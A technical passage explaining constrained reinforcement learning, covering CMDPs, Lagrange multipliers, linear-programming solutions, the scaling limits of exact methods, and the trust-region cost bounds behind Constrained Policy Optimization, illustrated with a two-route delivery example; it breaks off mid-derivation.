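# Constrained policy optimisation and the gap between constrained and unconstrained deep reinforcement learning agents

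## What a constrained agent is asked to do

In constrained reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to earn as much reward as it can while keeping a second quantity, the cost, below a limit set by a person. The cost counts whatever the designer wants to be rare, such as collisions, falls or broken objects. The standard mathematical model goes back to a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. Methods that apply it to neural networks came much later, and one of the best known, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), dates from 2017. An agent under a limit can never earn more than the best agent without one, and in practice it often earns much less. Researchers want to know how much of that loss the limit makes unavoidable.

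### Reinforcement learning in brief

A reinforcement learning agent acts in an environment over a series of steps. At each step the agent observes the state, which *Part 1* of OpenAI's introductory course defines as a complete description of the world at that moment. For a robot, the state might be a list of joint angles and speeds. The agent takes an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a numerical reward. One run from start to finish is an episode. If the next state depends only on the current state and action, the process is a Markov decision process (MDP).

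The agent's policy, $\pi(a|s)$, gives the probability of taking each action $a$ in each state $s$. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in the same state, while a randomised policy leaves some of the choice to chance. The difference matters a good deal when the agent is constrained.

The return is the total reward over an episode, often with later rewards discounted:

$$R = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

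The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward a hundred steps away counts for a little over a third of its undiscounted value. Since both the policy and the environment may be random, the agent tries to maximise the expected return, $J(\pi)$.

Many learning methods also rely on the advantage of an action in a given state, which is the expected return from taking that action now and following the policy afterwards, minus the expected return from following the policy throughout. A positive advantage means the action is better than the policy's average in that state.

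In a small problem, a table with one row per state can store the policy. This doesn't work for a walking robot, because its joint angles vary continuously and it will hardly ever meet exactly the same state twice. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network that takes the state as input and outputs action probabilities. The agent learns by adjusting the network's weights, and each adjustment changes its behaviour in many states at once. This lets the agent cope with states it has never seen, but also makes it harder to guarantee that improving behaviour in some states won't worsen it in others. Policy-gradient methods adjust the weights in the direction that raises expected return. A common one is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) lists among the major families of deep methods.

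### Adding a cost and a limit

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is an MDP with a cost signal alongside the reward. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a paper from OpenAI in 2019, use the simplest version. Their simulated robots move through cluttered rooms, and the cost is 1 on any step with an unsafe contact or a trespass into a danger area, and 0 otherwise. The expected total cost of a policy, $J_C(\pi)$, works just like the expected return, with costs in place of rewards. The agent's task is then

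$$\text{maximise } J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d,$$

where $d$ is the cost limit. The policies that meet the limit form the feasible set, $\{\pi : J_C(\pi) \le d\}$, and the agent wants the best policy in that set. With several kinds of cost there are several limits, and a feasible policy meets all of them. An unconstrained agent trains on reward alone; the ones that Ray and colleagues use for comparison get no information about the costs at all.

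A policy outside the feasible set is not a solution, however high its return. Feasible policies are compared only by return, so staying further below the limit than required is no advantage. Because $J_C$ is an expectation, the limit applies to the average over many episodes, and single episodes may exceed it.

### Two routes

Suppose a delivery vehicle makes the same trip again and again and picks one of two roads each time. The fast route pays 10 and costs 1. The slow route pays 4 and costs 0. The limit is 0.3 per trip. If the vehicle takes the fast route with probability $p$, then

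$$J = 10p + 4(1-p) = 4 + 6p, \qquad J_C = p.$$

Return rises with $p$, so the best feasible policy sets $p$ at the limit. It takes the fast route 30% of the time and earns 5.8 per trip on average. An unconstrained agent always takes the fast route and earns 10. The difference of 4.2 comes from the constraint, so a better learning algorithm can't close it while the limit stays at 0.3.

The best policy here has to randomise, because a feasible agent that always took the same road could only take the slow one, for a return of 4. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) reports Altman's result that a CMDP with finitely many states has an optimal policy that does not change over time but may need to be random. The survey mentions the randomness in connection with several constraints, but the two roads show that a single constraint can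 make it necessary.

The best policy can also depend on where the agent starts, which never happens in an ordinary MDP. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) gives an example with two states, left and right. On the left, the agent can stay, which earns nothing, or move right, which earns +1 on the main reward and −1 on a second signal whose average must not fall below zero. On the right, it stays and earns +1 on both. Only the first step counts. If the agent starts on the left 75% of the time, the best policy stays there with probability 2/3. If it starts there 60% of the time, that probability drops to 1/3, because more starts on the right raise the second signal's average and let the agent move right from the left more often.

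### Why a fixed penalty misses the mixture

The obvious alternative is to drop the limit, subtract $\lambda$ times the cost from the reward for some fixed $\lambda$, and run any ordinary algorithm. The fast route is then worth $10 - \lambda$, and the slow one is still worth 4. With a penalty of 5, the fast route is worth 5, so the agent always takes it and incurs more than three times the permitted cost. With a penalty of 7, the fast route is worth only 3, so the agent always takes the slow one and earns 1.8 less return than it could have within the limit. At exactly 6 the two routes tie, so the agent has no reason to prefer the 30% mixture to any other policy, including always taking the fast route.

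The number 6 does mean something, though. It is the Lagrange multiplier of the problem: the price per unit of cost at which the limit is just worth respecting. Raise the limit from 0.3 to 0.4 and the best return goes up by 0.6, which is 6 per unit. The formal device is the Lagrangian,

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big),$$

which fines the agent for cost above the limit and refunds it for cost below. For a price under 6 the agent's best response is the fast route, which gives $L = 10 - 0.7\lambda$. For a price over 6 it is the slow route, which gives $L = 4 + 0.3\lambda$. The two lines cross at $\lambda = 6$, the lowest value that the agent's best response can take, and the value there is 5.8. So the right price gives the best achievable return exactly. It does not give the policy that achieves it.

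Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) prove in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that every policy that solves the constrained problem is also optimal at the right multiplier, but many other policies may be optimal there too. In their example, an agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible at a base between them. Choosing each action by flipping a fair coin solves this problem. If the agent instead earns a weighted reward for being in each place, with the base's weight set to 1, its behaviour depends on the regional weights. It spends as much time as it can at the base when both are below 1, stays forever in one region when that region's weight is the largest, and is indifferent between all policies when every weight is 1.

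*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* explains why a solver that maximises the penalised reward can return the wrong policy. Any problem with a single fixed reward has a deterministic optimal policy, so the solver may return a deterministic policy even when all such policies are suboptimal for the constrained problem. The post compares this to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays all three moves at random, every strategy wins equally often on average, but only random play is safe if the opponent can adapt.

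The abrupt change in behaviour at a penalty of 6 comes partly from there being only two roads. If we add a third with a reward of 7 and a cost of 0.3, any penalty between about 4.3 and 10 makes the agent take it every time, which is the right behaviour under the limit. Real tasks offer many intermediate behaviours, so a well-chosen penalty may land close enough to the limit. But the designer has to know which range of penalties works, and that range depends on the payoffs of roads the agent has not yet driven.

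Mixing does not always solve the problem either. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025), which covers deep learning generally, gives the example of minimising $\cos x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$ while keeping $\sin x$ below some level between 0 and 1. With a penalty coefficient below 1, the solution is $x = \pi/2$, which violates the constraint. With a coefficient above 1, it is $x = 0$, which over-satisfies it. At exactly 1 the two endpoints tie, but the wanted point between them is not among the tied solutions, unlike in the two-route example.

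Their other complaints are more practical. In one example, they wanted to remove half of a neural network's parameters, and a systematic search over penalty coefficients took seven full training runs to get there. A coefficient has no natural units and seldom transfers to another task, whereas a limit of 0.3 collisions per trip means the same thing whichever algorithm is used. They also worry about accountability, because lowering a coefficient relaxes the safety requirement just as raising the limit does, but can look like routine tuning.

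Ramirez and colleagues exempt soft preferences from all this, as well as penalties that apply only to the excess over the limit. The two routes illustrate the second exemption. If the penalty is zero while the average cost is at or below 0.3, and more than 6 per unit of cost above that, the optimum is the 30% mixture. But this penalty depends on the average cost over many trips, so it cannot be attached to any single action.

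This bears on Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, which holds that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of one scalar reward. If it held without qualification, constraints would be at most a convenience. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues set out to specify the conditions under which it holds, rather than affirm or refute it outright. In *Reward is enough for convex MDPs*, Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021) show that a family of goals that includes constrained MDPs has no equivalent reward that depends only on the state and action and stays the same over time. That result does not apply when the penalty weight on a constraint changes during training, because the reward then changes too.

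### OpenAI's case for limits

The best-known argument for treating safety as a constraint is in OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the post that announced the simulated robot tasks. It gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money per trip and pays a fine per collision. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer fixes the fine in advance, and if trips pay well enough, the car may do best by driving recklessly and paying the fines. In the constrained version, the designer sets an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm adjusts the fine until the car meets it.

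Ray and colleagues argue that nobody can check before training which penalty corresponds to a given safety requirement. A penalty that is too small produces unsafe behaviour, while one that is too large may prevent the agent from learning the task. They add that safety requirements usually have a saturation point, past which reducing cost further no longer makes the system usefully safer. A limit on cost expresses this directly, whereas a weighted sum of reward and cost has no standard way to do so. They also conjecture that a cost function such as "do not physically strike a human" would carry over from one job to the next, whereas a reward for assembling one product would be of little use for assembling another.

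This argument is mostly about specification, and there it seems right, because people who run factories or roads think about acceptable rates, not exchange rates between collisions and money. Using a constraint does not make the learning problem easier, since an algorithm still has to find the penalty of 6 and then the mixture. The argument also assumes that the cost measures the right things, and Ray and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that constraints may only move the difficulty of specification somewhere else.

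### Safe at the end, or safe throughout

Their second objection to fixed penalties is that even a penalty that eventually produces a safe policy does not limit what the agent does during training. A constraint can require either that the final policy be feasible or that the agent stay within the limit throughout training.

Researchers differ on whether constraints must hold during training or only in the trained agent. Kushwaha and colleagues define safe reinforcement learning as covering both training and deployment. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses constraints only to specify the behaviour the designer wants from the trained agent, and does not require that behaviour during exploration. This can be reasonable if all the training takes place in a simulator, where a crash uses up only computing time. The stricter requirement matters once the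 agent learns on real roads. OpenAI expected more training to move into the real world because simulators would not capture things like human behaviour well enough.

The CMDP defines which policies are feasible and which of those is best, but not how an agent should behave before it has found one. Ray and colleagues therefore evaluate the final policy and the training run separately. For the final policy, they record average return and average cost per episode. For the training run, they record the cost rate, which is the total cost incurred during training divided by the number of steps. The cost rate therefore reflects everything the agent did, not just separate test episodes.

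The two measures can easily give different results. Suppose the delivery agent makes 1,000 trips while learning, takes the fast route on all of the first 200, and then settles on the ideal 30%. Its final policy is feasible and achieves the full return of 5.8. But its expected cost over the run is 200 plus 240, or 0.44 per trip, well over the limit of 0.3. To bring the whole run down to the limit, it would have had to take the fast route on only 12.5% of the remaining trips, which would have lowered its return.

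Ray and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in the cost rate. A long run can average away a bad beginning, and a run that swings between very safe and very dangerous can score the same as a steady one. A low cost rate is also hard to achieve when the agent starts with no knowledge of the roads, because it learns that the fast route has a cost of 1 by driving it. OpenAI said it hoped for a car that learns to avoid accidents without having to experience them, which requires the agent to know something about the danger before it starts driving.

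## Why exact methods for constraints work only in small problems

For a small CMDP with known transition probabilities, linear programming finds the best feasible policy exactly. Nobody has made this work for a walking robot. Whether constrained agents in general work only in low dimensions depends on what is counted as a dimension.

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) introduced CPO in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, where they trained a simulated humanoid under one cost limit. The humanoid's state consists of 102 numbers, and its policy network has hidden layers of 64 and 32 units, giving about 9,000 adjustable weights. The state is too large for linear programming and for the exact forms of reachability analysis and Lyapunov methods. The number of weights causes trouble for methods that run a computationally demanding optimisation over all the weights at every update. The number of limits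 rarely matters, except in methods that turn a single limit into one constraint per state.

### Choosing visits instead of actions

Backward induction solves an ordinary MDP with a fixed number of steps. The solver picks the best action in each state at the last step, uses the resulting values to pick the best actions one step earlier, and so on back to the start. This works because the best action in a state doesn't depend on what the agent would do in states it might have visited instead. Under a cost limit, the best action can depend on those other states, because all the states share one budget. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020) point out in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* that the principle behind backward induction may then fail, and the solver has to choose the actions for all the states together.

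Altman's method does this by changing the unknowns. Instead of choosing action probabilities, the solver chooses how often each state-action pair occurs. The occupancy measure of a policy is

$$x(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s,\, a_t = a),$$

the expected number of times the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later visits discounted. Return and cost are both linear in $x$, so the whole problem becomes a linear programme:

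$$\max_{x \ge 0} \sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\,x(s,a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{s,a} c(s,a)\,x(s,a) \le d,$$

$$\sum_a x(s,a) = \mu(s) + \gamma \sum_{s',a'} P(s|s',a')\,x(s',a') \quad \text{for every state } s.$$

Here $\mu(s)$ is the probability of starting in $s$, and $P(s|s',a')$ is the probability of moving to $s$ after taking action $a'$ in $s'$. The cost row is the safety requirement. The flow equations, one per state, rule out impossible visit counts by requiring that, apart from discounting, the agent acts in a state only as often as it starts or arrives there. Dividing each count by the total for its state gives the policy, $\pi(a|s) = x(s,a)/\sum_{a'} x(s,a')$. In a state with no visits, the policy can choose any action.

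At least two published versions of this programme scale the cost limit incorrectly. In *Achieving Õ(1/ε) Sample Complexity for Constrained Markov Decision Process*, Jiang and Ye (2024) multiply every $x$ by $1-\gamma$ so that the visits sum to 1. The cost limit has to shrink by the same factor, but they leave it unchanged, as does the survey by Kushwaha and colleagues. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the programme as printed would allow a hundred times the intended cost.

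The delivery vehicle's choice between two roads needs no discounting, so it fits the version in *Resource-Driven Mission-Phasing Techniques for Constrained Agents in Stochastic Environments* (2014), where $x$ is a plain expected count. Writing $x_F$ and $x_S$ for the fast and slow routes, the programme is

$$\max\; 10x_F + 4x_S \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_F + x_S = 1, \quad x_F \le 0.3, \quad x_F, x_S \ge 0.$$

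The flow equation here only requires one choice per trip. Substituting it into the objective gives $4 + 6x_F$, which increases with $x_F$. The cost constraint limits $x_F$ to 0.3, so the solution is the 30% mixture, with a return of 5.8. The linear programme can find this solution directly because it is a corner of the feasible region, and a linear programme like this one always has an optimum at a corner. On a longer trip, the flow equations also link later choices to earlier ones. If half of the fast trips led to a ford where the vehicle could cross or wait, the programme would gain the equation $x_{\text{cross}} + x_{\text{wait}} = 0.5\,x_F$.

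The solver also returns the Lagrange multiplier. Every linear programme has a dual, whose variables give the rate at which the optimal value changes as each constraint is relaxed. For the two roads, the dual minimises $0.3y + z$ subject to $y + z \ge 10$, $z \ge 4$ and $y \ge 0$, where $y$ is the multiplier. The solution is $y = 6$ and $z = 4$, which again gives a total of 5.8.

Each extra limit adds little computation in this formulation because it adds only one row. Extra limits also add little randomness to the policy. Jiang and Ye use a standard result that some optimal solution has no more non-zero entries than the number of states plus the number of binding cost limits. If the agent visits every state, each state needs at least one non-zero entry, so a single limit allows at most one additional entry. The agent then needs to randomise in at most one state, between two actions.

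### Counting the cells

The programme has one variable for every state-action pair and one flow equation for every state. A road network with 1,000 junctions and four exits at each gives 4,000 variables, which is easy. A robot's state varies continuously, so the designer first has to cut each coordinate into bins. With ten bins for each state coordinate and ten levels for each action coordinate, the three robots in the CPO experiments give these numbers:

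| Robot | State coordinates | Action coordinates | Cells | Variables in the programme | Network weights (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 9 | 2 | $10^9$ | $10^{11}$ | 2,800 |
| Ant (four legs) | 32 | 8 | $10^{32}$ | $10^{40}$ | 4,500 |
| Humanoid | 102 | 10 | $10^{102}$ | $10^{112}$ | 9,000 |

At eight bytes per variable, the point robot's programme would take 800 gigabytes just to store, which is difficult but feasible. The humanoid's programme will never fit on any computer. The network grows far more slowly, because each extra state coordinate adds only 64 weights but multiplies the number of cells by ten.

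Ten bins is also coarse, since each bin would cover 18 degrees for a joint that turns through 180 degrees. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) calculates the same growth with 101 points per coordinate. Two coordinates give 10,201 points, four give more than $10^8$, and six give more than $10^{12}$. Storing one number per point for six coordinates takes several terabytes. A robot arm with six joints has at least twelve coordinates, because each joint has a position and a velocity, and twelve coordinates give more than $10^{24}$ points. If the best action also depends on the time remaining, the programme needs a separate copy of every variable for each time step.

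A grid only approximates the continuous problem. Saldi (2018), in *Finite-State Approximations to Discounted and Average Cost Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, proves that the optimal value of the finite problem converges to that of the original as the grid becomes finer. For any particular grid, though, the linear programme exactly solves a slightly different problem, so a policy that just meets the limit there may exceed it on the real robot.

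Some researchers have tried to compress the programme instead, mostly for MDPs without cost limits, where the same growth occurs. One approach describes the value of every state with a small set of features. According to *Efficient Planning in Large MDPs with Weak Linear Function Approximation* (2020), this cuts the number of variables to the number of features but leaves one constraint for each state-action pair, so the problem remains intractable unless the solver discards or combines most of the constraints. *Large-Scale Markov Decision Problems via the Linear Programming Dual* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Bartlett and colleagues, 2019) approximates the occupancy measures. Its algorithm scales with the size of the approximation rather than the number of states, but it only competes with the best policy that the approximation can represent, which may be poor.

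All this assumes that the designer knows the transition probabilities. An agent that has to estimate them needs data about the states, and the known guarantees weaken as the number of states grows. The best worst-case bounds that Jiang and Ye report for ordinary MDPs require a number of samples proportional to the number of state-action pairs. Their own bound improves on these when the designer wants high accuracy, but it grows with the fourth power of the number of states. With $10^9$ cells, both kinds of bound require too many samples to be practical.

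### Reachability and Lyapunov functions

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is another exact method, used in control engineering for a stricter requirement than a limit on average cost. *Exact and Efficient Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Decoupled Systems* (Chen and Tomlin, 2015) defines the reachable set as the states from which some control can drive the system into a target set despite the worst disturbance. For collision avoidance, the corresponding calculation finds the states from which the worst disturbance can force a collision whatever the controller does. A system that stays out of those states can always avoid the collision.

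The usual algorithm computes a value at every point of a grid over the state space, and the engineer reads the set of dangerous states and the best control from the resulting table. *A Classification-based Approach for Approximate Reachability* (2018) reports that grid methods handle a wide range of systems but scale poorly. The more scalable alternatives it mentions require linear or affine dynamics. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017), an overview of the field, states that the computation required grows exponentially with the number of continuous state variables, and Chen and Tomlin put the practical limit at about five.

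Exact methods can get past this size limit when the system splits into parts that don't affect each other. Suppose a six-coordinate system consists of three independent pairs. At 101 points per coordinate, three separate grids need 30,603 points in total, while a single grid over all six coordinates needs more than a trillion. Chen and Tomlin show how to rebuild the exact full solution from the solutions for the parts. A legged robot doesn't split like this, since moving one leg shifts the weight on the others.

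Lyapunov methods break the cost limit $d$ into a check at each state. A Lyapunov function $L$ assigns each state an allowance for the cost still to come. The allowance at the start must not exceed $d$, and in every state the expected immediate cost plus the discounted expected allowance at the next state must not exceed the current allowance. Any policy that passes all these checks is feasible. For example, consider a trip with two junctions, a cost limit of 0.3 and no discounting. If the allowances are 0.3 at the first junction, 0.15 at the second and 0 at the end, the policy may incur an expected cost of up to 0.15 at each junction, so it can choose its action at each one independently.

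To construct good allowances, the method needs a feasible policy, whose unused budget it distributes over the states. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2019) describes how an earlier version from 2018 then improves the policy by solving a linear programme at each step. The programme has one constraint per state, and each constraint sums over all the actions. With continuous states there are infinitely many constraints, and with continuous actions each one contains an integral. The method therefore avoids one enormous optimisation over visits, but its number of constraints still grows with the number of states. The proofs for the 2018 algorithms cover only finite CMDPs with known models.

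The 2019 version uses neural networks to handle continuous robots. It either moves the network's weights towards the set that satisfies linearised constraints, or adds a layer that corrects each action before the robot takes it. Chow and colleagues say that this keeps every policy during training safe "ignoring errors resulting from function approximation". These errors arise from using a network instead of a table, and when they cause a violation, a fallback update reduces the constraint cost. Chow and colleagues tested the algorithms on simulated robots and on a real Fetch robot moving around indoors.

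### Why sampling is not enough

Policy search avoids the grid by adjusting the weights of one network and estimating return and cost from episodes. This estimation works well for the agent's current policy, regardless of the number of state coordinates. The agent averages the cost over its episodes, and the error depends on the number of episodes and how much their costs vary.

A constrained update requires the cost of a policy that the agent has not run yet, and running the policy to check whether it is feasible could itself violate the constraint. Estimating one policy's cost from data that another policy produced is called off-policy evaluation, which Achiam and colleagues, citing Nan Jiang and Lihong Li, treat as a known difficulty.

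Part of the difficulty is that a new policy visits different states. For any current policy $\pi$ and proposed policy $\pi'$,

$$J_C(\pi') - J_C(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^{\pi'},\, a \sim \pi'}\big[A_C^{\pi}(s,a)\big],$$

where $A_C^{\pi}$ is the advantage measured in cost and $d^{\pi'}$ is the discounted distribution of states that $\pi'$ visits. The agent can estimate the advantages from its existing data. It can't sample from $d^{\pi'}$ without running $\pi'$. (CPO substitutes the states that the current policy visits, which is accurate only for small changes.)

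The standard alternative is to reweight the old data. Suppose the vehicle takes the fast route on 10% of trips and is considering 30%. Out of 1,000 past trips, about 100 were fast. Counting each of those three times gives an estimated cost of 0.3 per trip, which is correct. But a robot takes hundreds of actions per episode, and an episode's weight is the product of the ratios of new to old probability for all its actions. If the new policy makes each of 100 actions 10% more likely, the episode gets a weight of almost 14,000. If it makes each of them 10% less likely, the weight is about 0.00003. A few episodes then dominate the estimate, which becomes too erratic to test against a limit. And if the current policy never takes the fast route, reweighting cannot estimate that route's cost at all.

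### Constrained policy search before CPO

Achiam and colleagues describe several earlier attempts to add constraints to policy search. They focus on what these methods lacked because they were arguing for their own, but the gaps they identify are fairly specific.

In 2007, Eiji Uchibe and Kenji Doya proposed a gradient method that projects the gradient when a constraint becomes active, so that the update no longer moves the policy towards violating it. The method requires little computation and suits a policy with many weights. Achiam and colleagues object that it cannot prevent a policy from becoming unsafe, because the correction only begins once the policy has reached the limit. A single update can still take a policy from well below the limit to above it.

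In 2015, Haitham Bou Ammar and colleagues published a method with theoretical backing for agents that learn a series of tasks under safety constraints. The number of weights is the obstacle, because each update requires solving a semidefinite programme, an optimisation over matrices that Achiam and colleagues consider to need too much computation for deep networks. The method also assumes that the constraints are linear in the policy's parameters. In the example of the two roads, this would be true if the parameter were $p$ itself, since the cost equals $p$. If a network outputs a number $\theta$ and converts it to a probability by $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, the cost is nonlinear in $\theta$, and with several layers it is a far more complicated function of the weights.

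In the same year, Yinlam Chow, Mohammad Ghavamzadeh and two co-authors used a primal-dual method, which adjusts the policy and the penalty for violations at the same time. Achiam and colleagues accept that such methods can converge to policies within the limits. Policies during training are not guaranteed to stay within them, because the penalty may still be too low when the agent discovers a behaviour that earns high reward but violates the limits.

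Others avoided the problem. In 2016, Shai Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had a network learn what a car should try to do and left safety to a trajectory planner that involved no learning. Zachary Lipton and colleagues (2017) gave agents an "intrinsic fear" of catastrophic events, a heuristic that imposes no limit. Achiam and colleagues claimed that CPO was the first policy search method for CMDPs that both guaranteed constraint satisfaction throughout training and worked with any kind of policy, including neural networks. In their abstract, they claim only "near-constraint satisfaction", which is more accurate.

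### Do constrained agents work only in low dimensions?

Exact guarantees seem to be confined to low-dimensional problems, unless the problem has some helpful structure. Such a guarantee is a proof that the policy the agent actually uses meets the limit on the system where it actually runs. In April 2026, Kushwaha and colleagues still described the linear programme as suitable for moderate numbers of states and actions and "not directly applicable to large-scale problems". Approximate methods can handle larger problems. In 2017, CPO trained a humanoid to run in a circle while keeping its cost close to the limit. The policy's 9,000 weights did not prevent this, because the approximate problem that CPO solves at each update has a dual with only two variables when there is one limit.

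Even in small problems, guarantees weaken when a method that needs less computation replaces the linear programme. For agents that learn an unknown finite CMDP, Efroni and colleagues could bound the sum of all violations if the algorithm solves a linear programme in each episode. For algorithms that adjust a multiplier instead, they could bound only the sum of cost minus limit, in which a safe episode cancels an unsafe one. Under a limit of 0.3, for example, policies with expected costs of 0.6 and 0 in alternate episodes would bring this sum to zero over each pair of episodes, although every other policy breaks the limit. Efroni and colleagues left open whether multiplier methods can do better.

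Recent work has extended guarantees to larger systems by exploiting their structure. *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems* (Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain, preprint, April 2026) is an example. Its simulated quadrotor flies in a vertical plane and has six state variables: two positions, two velocities, the pitch angle and its rate of change. Pitch affects the quadrotor's position and velocity, but they don't affect its pitch. The paper therefore trains the agent on a reduced-order model with only the positions and velocities, where the agent chooses a pitch angle and gets it instantly. On the full system, a conventional controller tries to follow the pitch angles that the agent requests.

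The cost is 1 for every step outside the safe region. An episode that ever leaves the region therefore costs at least 1, so if the expected total cost on the reduced model is at most $\delta$, the probability of leaving is at most $\delta$ as well. For the full system, Rabiei and colleagues prove that the probability of staying safe throughout is at least

$$1 - \delta - \frac{L}{1-\alpha}\,(e_0 + \beta D).$$

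The simplification introduces the last term, which grows with the initial tracking error $e_0$, the fraction $\alpha$ of the error that remains after each step, and the total amount $D$ by which the requested pitch changes during the flight. $\beta$ converts $D$ into tracking error, and $L$ measures how strongly a pitch error disturbs the vehicle's motion. A designer can compensate for this term by training with a stricter $\delta$.

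In the experiments, the quadrotor had to reach a point on the edge of the safe region, and Rabiei and colleagues tested many controller settings from 100 starting conditions each. Violations occurred only with slow, weakly damped controllers, which fits the theorem's prediction that better tracking preserves safety. But the theorem assumes a policy that meets the limit on the reduced model, and the training did not strictly enforce that. It used a discounted cost and, in the formula as printed, divided it by the episode length, so it limited the average cost per step to 0.025, whereas the theorem requires the total cost to be that small. The flights alone can't make up for this missing guarantee, since no failures in 100 attempts is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of almost 3%.

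## The trust-region update with constraints

CPO keeps each new policy close to the current one, so the new policy will visit roughly the same states as those in the existing data. The agent can then estimate the new policy's cost before running it, with a provable bound on the error. This approach comes from Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), an unconstrained method that limits how far the policy moves in each update but ignores cost.

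### How far a policy moves

A small change in a network's weights can alter its behaviour a great deal, while a large change can leave it almost the same. TRPO and CPO therefore compare action probabilities instead of weights. Their measure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which in a state $s$ is

$$D_{KL}(\pi'\|\pi)[s] = \sum_a \pi'(a|s)\,\ln\frac{\pi'(a|s)}{\pi(a|s)}.$$

The divergence is zero if the two policies agree in that state and positive otherwise. If the delivery vehicle currently takes the fast route on 10% of trips, raising that to 30% gives a divergence of $0.3\ln 3 + 0.7\ln(0.7/0.9)$, or about 0.154.

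The trust region is the set of policies whose KL divergence from the current policy, averaged over the states that the current policy visits, is at most a chosen number $\delta$. The robot experiments used $\delta = 0.01$ for both TRPO and CPO. With that setting, the vehicle can raise its probability of taking the fast route from 10% to about 14.5% in one update, and it needs four updates to reach 30%. If the current policy never takes the fast route, every policy that does has an infinite KL divergence from it. The trust region therefore excludes those policies, for which the data would contain nothing to reweight.

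The simulated robots choose continuous actions by drawing from a normal distribution centred on the network's output. If the standard deviation stays the same, $\delta = 0.01$ lets the centre of a single action coordinate move by about 14% of it per update.

### TRPO and the states it leaves out

Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, asked how large a step a policy can take without risking a fall in return. They started from an identity that relates the costs of two policies. Written in terms of return, the new policy's return minus the old policy's equals the old policy's advantage, averaged over the new policy's states and actions and divided by $1-\gamma$.

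The proof starts from the definition of an action's advantage as the expected value of $r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$, where $V(s)$ is the old policy's expected return from state $s$ and $s'$ is the next state. If we add up the discounted advantages along an episode of the new policy, every $V$ cancels except the one at the start, leaving the new policy's return minus the old policy's.

Schulman and colleagues replace $d^{\pi'}$, the distribution of states that the new policy visits, with $d^{\pi}$, the old policy's. The result is the surrogate

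$$L_\pi(\pi') = J(\pi) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi},\,a\sim\pi'}\big[A^{\pi}(s,a)\big].$$

This also removes the worst of the reweighting problem, because the surrogate needs only one probability ratio per action rather than the product of all the ratios in an episode. But the estimate is biased, because it ignores how updating the policy changes the states the agent visits.

To illustrate this error, suppose the fast route leads to a ford, and crossing it has a cost of 1 while everything else has a cost of 0. The vehicle takes the fast route on 10% of trips and crosses the ford on 10% of those, so its expected cost is 0.01. If a new policy doubles both probabilities, the true cost rises to 0.04, but the surrogate for cost gives 0.03. The surrogate includes the extra visits to the ford at the old crossing rate and the extra crossings at the old visiting rate, but not the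 extra crossings on the extra visits. If the new policy instead raises both probabilities to 50%, the true cost is 0.25 and the surrogate gives 0.09.

The missing part is the product of two changes, so it shrinks much faster than the step does. For a small enough step, the surrogate and the true return change at the same rate. Schulman and colleagues turn this into a bound that builds on a 2002 result by Sham Kakade and John Langford:

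$$J(\pi') \ge L_\pi(\pi') - \frac{4\gamma A_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\max_s D_{KL}(\pi\|\pi')[s],$$

where $A_{\max}$ is the largest advantage, positive or negative, of any action in any state. An algorithm that maximised the right-hand side at every update could never reduce the return. At $\gamma = 0.99$, however, the coefficient in front of the divergence is 39,600 times $A_{\max}$, so the steps would be tiny.

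Schulman and colleagues found it hard to choose a penalty coefficient that worked reliably, so they dropped the penalty and maximised the surrogate inside a trust region. The same difficulty is the usual complaint about fixed penalties on cost. They also replaced the largest divergence in any state with the average divergence, because a separate limit for every state would be impractical. They call this replacement a heuristic.

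In experiments, TRPO learned to control a simulated swimmer, hopper and walker with networks of up to about 8,200 weights. The natural policy gradient, a similar method with a fixed penalty on divergence, handled the easier problems but never produced a hopping or walking gait that moved forward. Schulman and colleagues could test the limit on the largest divergence only on a small pole-balancing task, where the agent learned somewhat more slowly.

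### Bounding the cost of the next policy

CPO adds a surrogate for cost to this scheme. The safety claim depends on how far the new policy's true cost can exceed that surrogate, and Achiam and colleagues work out this limit in three steps.

Let $\bar A(s)$ be the average cost advantage of the new policy's actions in state $s$, and let $\epsilon$ be the largest absolute value of $\bar A(s)$ in any state. The true change in cost averages $\bar A$ over the new policy's states, and the surrogate averages it over the old policy's states. The error is therefore

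$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s \big(d^{\pi'}(s)-d^{\pi}(s)\big)\,\bar A(s) \;\le\; \frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma}\,\sum_s \big|d^{\pi'}(s)-d^{\pi}(s)\big|.$$

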